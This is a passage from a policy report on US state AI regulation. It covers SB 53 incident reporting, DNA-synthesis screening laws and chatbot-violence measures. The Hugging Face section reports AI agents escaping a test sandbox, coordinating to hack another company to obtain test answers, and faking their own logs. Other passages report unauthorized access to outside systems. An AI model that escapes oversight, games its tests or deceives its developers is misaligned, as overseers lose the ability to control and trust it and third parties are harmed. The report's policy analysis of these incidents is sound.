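OpenAI also appears to have acted on its own threshold. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found its forthcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. The law may have had little to do with this decision, which came soon after the Hugging Face hack.

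The public doesn't yet know how many incident reports California has received. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and yearly summaries of anonymous, combined information aren't required until January 1, 2027. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports with Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, but the office only has to review those from developers.

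Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the subject, said at a hearing on August 10 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An ordinary resident is even less likely to be able to tell.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, is more hopeful. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Making companies disclose what they know should help the state choose better rules later.

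Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" but want California to build up the organizations that can evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The early decisions they consider important include how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports deserve urgent attention. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organizations with a stake in those decisions. One writer is now at Cal OES, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

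The weakness in incident reporting was already plain by then, because of what had happened at OpenAI in July.

### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To get a true measurement, it turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to have no internet access.

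The agents found an unknown flaw, got out of the sandbox and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told the company days later.

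Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

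### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't fit.

| Reportable event | The Hugging Face hack | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no mass casualties and limited financial damage | No |
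| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents escaped and faked logs | Unclear |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the deception category applies only when several conditions are met at once. One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer. When they wrote in July, nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and one could argue that the agents had just used every available means to solve the task. METR and Redwood's later findings about faked logs make that argument look much weaker.

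The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would fake their logs or attack a real company, so this exemption probably doesn't apply. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exemption is narrower than that.

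The hardest requirement is that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the hack was far from a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. But SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents carried one out together without their developer noticing. Someone could reasonably call that a materially higher risk, but a company's lawyers could also reasonably disagree, and the company decides first whether to report.

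California officials took the company-friendly view. At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, but the agency still defended the law's limits in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

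The agency's concern is reasonable, because reports of minor incidents could overwhelm a small state office. But Arnold and Llerena argue that the state needs a report to find out how dangerous an event was, so requiring one only after the danger is clear makes little sense. They would require developers to report stolen models and losses of control even if nobody is hurt, and let them submit less urgent reports later or in batches. They also want agencies to be able to demand details. The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than the state would have learned from SB 53's four-item report.

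State Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. He may be right, since the bill did not require an injury or proof of deception. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the escape had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

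### Lawsuits under older laws

State attorneys general have acted without relying on SB 53. A coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding answers and citing possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). In October, California Attorney General Rob Bonta disclosed that he had subpoenaed the company, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

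Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of endangering the public and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appears to single out one company.

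The title page of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a statute on public nuisances (activities that endanger or obstruct the community). In some ways these laws suit the case better than SB 53 does. They don't require 50 casualties or an incident from a list of reportable ones, and they let a judge order a company to change how it tests its models. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a case even though SB 53's own penalties are small. The drawback is that a developer can't easily know in advance what a court will consider a nuisance.

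Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In November, four advocacy organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the hack and similar events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are asking for court orders, not damages. Private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for organizations whose own systems were not hacked.

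## Can states control the materials needed for a biological weapon?

States can partly control one important material, made-to-order DNA. In September 2026, California enacted AB 1864, which requires companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify the customers who order them. Five weeks later, the White House tightened a similar rule for federally funded research. Both rules leave gaps because DNA is easy to ship across borders and synthesis isn't the only way to make a dangerous pathogen.

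### Why lawmakers turned to DNA

Somebody has to turn a genetic sequence into a physical molecule before it can infect anyone, and many laboratories pay a company to do this. A scientist sends the sequence through a website, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. This trade has sped up vaccine development and lets small teams do work that once required a major institution.

Scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from pieces of DNA more than 20 years ago, so the danger is older than modern AI. In 2009, DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop voluntary safeguards. The federal government published its own voluntary guidance in 2010 and finished revising it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

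Checks on materials become more valuable as AI models improve. They also work no matter where the customer got the design, including from an open-weight or specialized biology model that no frontier AI law covers.

### What happens to an order

Suppose a small company in San Diego orders a piece of DNA. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern," stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing on the list, and the supplier fills them.

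If the software finds a match, the supplier has to find out whether the customer is legitimate. A match proves little by itself, since people who develop vaccines for a dangerous virus also need parts of its genetic code. The supplier might check that the customer's company exists and ask why it needs the material. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier ships the DNA. Otherwise, it refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

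The supplier also keeps a record of orders so that investigators can trace a dangerous sequence that screening missed. Record-keeping is one of six duties in the 2024 federal framework, along with screening orders, screening customers, reporting suspicious orders, protecting data and publicly confirming compliance (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

This system depends on a supplier seeing the sequence, but a laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA or RNA itself, without a supplier. By 2023, these machines were "increasingly common in modern laboratories" (Federal Register, 2023). The 2024 framework dealt mainly with their sale, by requiring the manufacturer to verify the buyer. But a legitimate buyer may employ someone with bad intentions, so it is safer if the machine also checks each sequence before making it.

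### California's earlier attempts

California legislators had worked on this problem since 2020. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) describes two bills that failed. The first, AB 1966, would have required the state health department to write screening guidelines and certify suppliers, but it died in committee. The second, AB 70, would have required suppliers either to join the industry consortium or to prove to the department that their screening was at least as good.

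Governor Newsom vetoed AB 70 in 2021. He objected that the department would have had to collect fees from companies before the program existed. He also questioned whether a mixture of state and federal rules was the best approach to "an issue of international magnitude."

In 2022, legislators passed AB 1963, a much narrower law that covered purchasing by public universities and put no duties on their suppliers. It required California State University, and asked the University of California, to write guidance on buying from suppliers that take steps to prevent misuse, according to the University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products*.

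### What AB 1864 requires

AB 1864, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, avoids the problem with fees because it uses an existing federal standard and creates no state program. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups behind SB 53, sponsored it. Anthropic and the California Medical Association supported it, and the Judiciary Committee received no letters against it. The Assembly approved the final version 77 to 0. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, along with several AI laws (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

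The law applies to "providers", which make and distribute synthetic DNA or RNA as a commercial service, and "manufacturers", which make and distribute benchtop synthesizers. Both must follow the federal Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, as revised in September 2024, if they produce these goods in California or sell or deliver them to a customer there. A Boston supplier therefore has to comply when it ships to San Diego, and a company that produces the goods in San Diego has to comply wherever its customers are.

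Customers have no duties under AB 1864 unless they are also providers or manufacturers. A scientist who makes DNA for a colleague as part of a collaboration is not a provider. The law also exempts certain activities by customers, such as drug research and gene therapy.

The federal government wrote the framework partly as advice, so legislators had to convert it into binding rules. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), suppliers in California must follow the framework's provisions that use the word "should" but may choose whether to follow those that use "encouraged."

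Each supplier must also post a statement, called an attestation, on a public website saying that it complies. Customers can then easily find a supplier that promises to screen, but AB 1864 doesn't require anyone to test whether the screening works. A company could post its statement and use poor software for years without anyone noticing.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $5,000 for each day it continues. Only the attorney general can sue. In June, the bill's maximum was still $1,000 a day, but legislators raised it before the final vote. A supplier that ignored the law for a full year could owe about $1.8 million, which could ruin a small firm.

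### Why California froze the framework

AB 1864 uses only the September 2024 version of the framework. If a federal agency revises or replaces it, California's rules stay the same until the Legislature changes them.

Berman's original bill would have let the California Department of Public Health adopt its own regulations as an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1864* (2026). Legislators removed that option in May, and the department has no role in the final law.

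The law doesn't give a reason for the freeze, but an obvious one is that the federal framework could change. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. If California had required suppliers to follow whatever version was current, the White House could have weakened the state's law by rewriting the framework. The freeze also means suppliers know exactly which rules apply, but no state official can update those rules when the science changes.

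AB 1864 sets no general start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The framework at first covers sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (letters of genetic code). It was due to lower that minimum to 50 in October 2026 and to have suppliers look for shorter pieces that one customer could assemble into something dangerous. California delays both changes until October 13, 2027, which gives suppliers time to improve their software but leaves the law weaker for its first nine months.

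### Washington replaces the framework

The 2024 framework grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. ASPR, a federal health agency, says on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the framework applied only to recipients of federal funding for life-science research, who had to buy from suppliers that followed it. President Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to produce a new framework.

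In June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the White House that more than 400 days had passed and that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The White House published one on November 5, 15 months after the deadline. By then, California had enacted a law based on the old framework.

| | California's AB 1864 | Federal policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
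| Who must comply | Suppliers that produce in California or sell to customers there | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers |
| Privately funded buyers | Suppliers must screen their orders | No requirement |
| Who checks suppliers | Suppliers attest to their own compliance | A federal institute tests screening systems, and a public list names approved suppliers |
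| Shortest sequence | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2027 | 50 nucleotides |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000 a day | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| Fully in force | October 2027 | October 2027 |

The federal policy is stricter about the quality of screening. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screening systems can detect them. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers must also verify their customers and keep screening records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized, except for some limited offline use.

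California's law, AB 1864, reaches more buyers than the federal policy. The federal policy's main weakness is that it covers only federal grantees, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A startup with private investors, or a person working in a garage, can still buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that serve only such customers have little financial reason to start screening. AB 1864 gives them one if they produce or sell in California, but neither rule covers a private buyer in Nevada who orders from a company in Texas.

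A supplier that meets the new federal standard will probably meet most of the old one too, so the two shouldn't conflict much. But the supplier must still tell Californians that it follows a framework the federal government has dropped. The Legislature should let suppliers use the new federal standard instead, while keeping the old one as a minimum in case a later president weakens the policy. That would let the state benefit from NIST's tests without paying for its own.

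Those tests may not happen on time, because NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding." Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relayed his comments from the journal *Science*.

### The June 2026 letter and the bills in Congress

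Five months before the new policy, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from leaders of the AI and biotechnology industries, asked for a law that would cover every buyer in the country. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organize the letter and published it. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The letter had 69 signatures when it came out, according to NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology.

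The letter describes the evidence on current biological threats as "genuinely mixed," but warns that the need for expert knowledge may become a much weaker barrier as AI models improve. It also argues that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI," which helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside the heads of the AI companies.

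These companies stood to gain from mandatory DNA screening, which would put the cost on another industry and reduce the harm that someone could do with their models. But heads of DNA companies also signed, including Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, and a law would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. This motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but large firms could try to shape the details in their favor. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists such regulatory capture as a risk.

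The signers mainly wanted Congress to act, but they also suggested that states consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid conflicting laws. California did almost exactly this. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, has a bill on gene synthesis suppliers and equipment makers. The Assembly passed it on March 23, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its health committee, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers*.

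In Congress, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory screening standards, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, now propose them too. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into one law that covers every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test screening systems. NTI hopes Congress will pass the law early in the term that begins in January 2027, so members will have to reintroduce it.

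### Can attackers avoid screening?

A person who can't get DNA from a supplier that screens may look for one that doesn't. One signer of the June letter wrote in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (The Scientist) that California "deserves credit for acting" but state rules are "easy to route around." An attacker could have DNA shipped to a state without a screening law. AB 1864 covers foreign suppliers that ship to California, but the state would have the same trouble enforcing it abroad as with SB 53.

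Suppliers, however, want to sell in large markets. Hopkins thinks that requiring screening for access to the US market could spread the practice abroad without a treaty, because foreign firms would adopt it to keep their American customers. California's market alone is a weaker incentive than the whole country's, but a supplier that has installed screening software for its California orders can use it for all its other orders at little extra cost.

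An attacker might also split an order among several firms so that no single firm sees all of it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this concern about the federal policy. California's rule for October 2027 addresses only part of the problem, because a supplier can look for a pattern in a customer's orders but can't see what the customer bought elsewhere.

Good records are a partial solution. The June letter proposes that suppliers keep sequence data even for orders that look harmless on their own, so that investigators can trace them later. People may also be less willing to place orders they know can be traced. Under the new federal policy, screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which may notice connections that no supplier could. But this reporting helps only if at least one order is flagged, and investigators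 may trace the orders too late to prevent an epidemic.

AI design tools can also produce altered sequences that a screening system may fail to recognize. Developers can update their screening systems, and NTI wants NIST to test these systems against AI-designed sequences. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that adds a hidden mark to AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could check for the mark, but would find it only if the designer had used a tool that adds it. California's law will be hard to update for these changes because its standard dates from 2024 and no agency can revise it.

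Benchtop synthesizers already in use are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the federal policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to. AB 1864 also doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own, because it regulates sales.

### What screening costs

Under the framework that California uses, a supplier has to investigate a DNA customer only when an order contains a sequence of concern. Small laboratories might worry about delays and higher prices, but most laboratories should notice little change. Those that study dangerous pathogens will have to explain their orders more often. Esvelt expects the federal policy, which also puts duties on research institutions, to create a lot of work for their biosafety officers.

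Screening software need not cost suppliers much. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free or open-source tools, as well as commercial ones. Paying staff to review flagged orders is probably a bigger expense, especially for a small firm with no expert on pathogens. A tool that flags too many harmless orders would add to that expense, so NIST's tests should measure false alarms as well as missed threats.

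Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to prevent pandemics. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they set goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. California's public attestations and the federal list of approved suppliers make this harder because they show which suppliers comply, but honest customers need that information.

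Even if suppliers met all these targets, an attacker would need only one of them to make a mistake. Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and DNA screening doesn't protect against chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

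## What are states doing about chatbots that assist violence, and about armed machines?

States mostly use older laws when a chatbot helps someone plan violence. Florida is suing OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law after a shooting at a university. Texas has a newer law against AI that encourages violence, but it applies only when somebody intends that result. A California bill would make companies respond to users who threaten other people, but would let the companies decide whether to call the police.

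The frontier laws generally don't cover these attacks, which kill too few people and mostly involve guns.

### Three attacks

On January 1, 2025, a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the truck exploded. The blast injured seven other people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

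That April, a gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University (FSU). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the accused, a student there, asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. According to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), court filings list more than 200 AI messages as evidence. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual, widely available answers and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company told WPTV, a Florida television station, that it found the suspect's account after the attack and gave the information to the police.

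In the third case, OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia in June 2025, and its staff discussed telling the police. They decided that her messages did not meet the company's threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, according to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. She opened another account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and died herself. In December, McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, reported on new court filings that quote her chats. According to the filings, OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite warnings inside the company.

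Chat logs can show what a person was planning and when a company could have noticed, but not whether the violence would have happened without the chatbot. The Las Vegas soldier, for example, already had special forces training. In Tumbler Ridge, police had made several mental-health calls to the shooter's home and had once seized guns there (Diab, *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*), but OpenAI knew only what she had typed.

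### Florida takes OpenAI to court

Uthmeier opened a civil investigation of OpenAI over the FSU shooting and added a criminal one in April 2026. He said that if a person had given ChatGPT's answers, "we would be charging them with murder." Fortune (2026) reported that his prosecutors are examining whether the chatbot aided or abetted the crime.

This would be hard to prove. Someone who helps a criminal is usually guilty only if they meant to help, and a chatbot can't be a defendant. Prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI or its employees had the necessary state of mind, though the employees probably never saw the conversation before the shooting. Uthmeier himself said he was uncertain whether the company was criminally liable.

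According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, his subpoenas demand OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes, along with organization charts and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Prosecutors evidently want the charts and lists to identify who at OpenAI could have acted.

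The known result so far is a civil lawsuit filed in June by Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). The state accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, failing to warn Floridians of its dangers and creating a public nuisance. A civil case doesn't require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting to happen. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026).

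Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to halt ChatGPT's development. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion goes well beyond the shooting, citing the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site, and the collection of young children's data. OpenAI answered that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

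The order would be a poor remedy for the shooting, because people could presumably keep using the existing ChatGPT while OpenAI stopped developing new versions. An order to improve how the company reviews threatening conversations would address the problem more directly.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions. They warned that a chatbot could fuel a user's anger or urge impulsive action, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) expected more enforcement.

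### When is it illegal for AI to encourage violence?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. This is narrower than the ABA Journal's description of the act as prohibiting the use of AI to encourage self-harm or violence.

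An extremist group would clearly break the Texas law if it built a chatbot that praises past killers and urges users to copy them, even if no user acted on the advice. If a general-purpose chatbot answered a future gunman's questions about ammunition, its developer would not break this rule, because the developer did not aim to encourage him. That would probably be true even if the developer knew that a few of its millions of users would ask such questions for bad reasons, since knowing that misuse will happen is different from intending it.

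The Texas ban therefore would not cover the FSU case as OpenAI describes it. It is most useful against people who set out to make a malicious product, who are also the least likely to obey it. But without the intent requirement, a company might be liable whenever its chatbot helped with a violent novel or explained how a historical massacre happened and a reader took it as encouragement.

New Hampshire's HB 143 also requires intent. It bars certain online services, including open-ended chatbots, from communicating with the intent to encourage a child to "imminently engage in" violent crime, self-harm or several other activities, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. A chatbot that spent months making a 15-year-old angrier might not violate it, because the violence would not be imminent.

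Other legislators want to hold companies responsible for what their systems say, whatever the companies intended.

| Measure | What it covers | Depends on the company's intent? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI governance act | AI meant to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Encouraging a child toward imminent violence or other harm | Yes | Enacted in 2025 |
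| Ohio HB 524 | AI models that generate content encouraging self-harm or violence | Not as its sponsors describe it | Introduced |
| California AB 1064 | Companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm a child | No | Vetoed in 2025 |
| California AB 1988 | Companion chatbots whose users express an intent to harm themselves or others | No | In Assembly committees in April 2026 |

Ohio's bill would allow penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, with the money going to the state's suicide and crisis hotline, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. California's AB 1064 would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). These harms included encouraging a child to be violent, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill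 because he thought such broad restrictions might in effect ban minors from using chatbots. His concern was reasonable, since a developer can hardly promise that a chatbot will never say something dangerous.

The companion chatbot laws already in force mostly concern suicide. California requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and New York requires them to offer crisis resources to users who want to harm themselves. Neither requirement applies to users who say they want to hurt other people.

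### A pause, then a human reviewer

AB 1988, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, would extend California's approach to cover threats against other people. Operators would have to monitor conversations for a "credible crisis expression," a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. They would have to consider context and not rely on keywords alone.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to kill his former boss. The chatbot must warn him that it has detected a crisis, urge him to talk to someone and display the 988 crisis line. If he repeats the threat within 72 hours, the chatbot must stop answering him until an employee or agent of the company has read the exchange, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. If he repeats it after that period, he will presumably get only another warning.

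The reviewer could end the pause, close the man's account or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities." In the text that the Assembly's privacy committee considered in April, these were only examples of what a company's policy might include, so a company could lawfully review a serious threat without notifying anyone. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, however, summarized the bill as requiring a policy that includes notification.

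The bill is mainly meant to prevent suicide, which is why it relies so heavily on a crisis line. A pause may help a desperate person calm down, but someone carefully planning a murder could open an account with another company, much as the Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her suspension by opening a new account.

The committee thinks general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, so the bill could cover a large number of conversations. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill because it thought the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad.

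### Should companies have to warn the police?

Many therapists already have such a duty. In 1969, a patient at a University of California hospital killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his doctors that he intended to. The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit them to do so, and four that have no such rule.

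Lior wants courts to recognize a limited duty for AI companies too. Therapists have to break confidentiality to warn someone, and AI companies generally owe their users less confidentiality to begin with. The companies also have automated systems that flag dangerous conversations. Google's system allegedly flagged one Florida man's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company neither restricted nor suspended it. He later took his own life, and his father alleges in a lawsuit that the Gemini chatbot had also pushed him to "stage a mass casualty attack" near Miami's airport. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

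States might not need a new law to create this duty. Courts in some states developed the therapists' duty through their own decisions, so a court could extend it to AI, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* points out.

The biggest practical problem is false alarms. People write crime novels with chatbots, play violent games and say things in anger that they don't mean. Diab notes that even health professionals, who may know a patient's history and whether the patient has a gun, struggle to predict violence. A company facing penalties for missing a threat would have good reason to report anything doubtful.

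An example with made-up numbers shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them are planning an attack. If an automated system detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, it would flag 450 planners and about 50,000 harmless people. More than 99% of the people flagged would be harmless.

Human reviewers could greatly improve these figures. If they dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the real threats, the police would receive 360 useful reports and about 500 mistaken ones. But Diab doubts that anyone can judge people that accurately from text alone.

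Each mistaken report could send police to an innocent person's home. People who know this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it could have persuaded to get help. Requiring companies to search every conversation would also raise a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and courts may treat a company as the government's agent if the law forces it to search. Congress avoided much of this problem with child sexual abuse material by requiring online services to report what they find without requiring them to look for it.

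But requiring AI companies to report what they know gives them a reason to learn less, and Fortune (2026) warned that they might cut back their monitoring. Lior replies that courts would probably not excuse deliberate ignorance when the danger is so well known. She would also limit the duty to conversations that the companies' systems have already flagged.

A company may also not know whom to warn. Tarasoff's killer had named her, but a user who says he hates everyone at his school has not identified a victim. The company could still tell the police, as long as the law made clear how specific a threat has to be.

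Diab considers sending reports to an independent agency whose trained staff would forward only the serious ones to the police. This would save the police some work, but the agency would still depend on companies scanning private conversations. He prefers voluntary agreements like the one Canada reached with OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI promised to set up a direct line to the national police, bring in outside experts to improve its reviews, and re-examine old cases.

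A legal duty to report makes the most sense after a human reviewer has concluded that a threat is serious. It would stop a company from keeping quiet for business reasons, without requiring it to report every grim remark. But even this duty might not have led to a report about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed her messages and decided that the danger was not immediate enough. To cover such a case, legislators would have to set a lower threshold than OpenAI's, which would produce more false alarms.

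### How far do free speech and platform law protect chatbots?

Victims of the FSU shooting are testing these limits in federal court. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss three of their lawsuits, arguing that a chatbot company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In an earlier filing, OpenAI said it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported.

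If ChatGPT is a product, the victims can argue that its design was defective, and under some rules they do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two people who became seriously ill after relying on it. The victims' best answer is that they object to ChatGPT's design, including how it responds to signs of danger, as well as the facts it supplied.

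The First Amendment also protects much speech about violence. Under a 1969 Supreme Court decision, a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Plain answers about guns would rarely meet that test.

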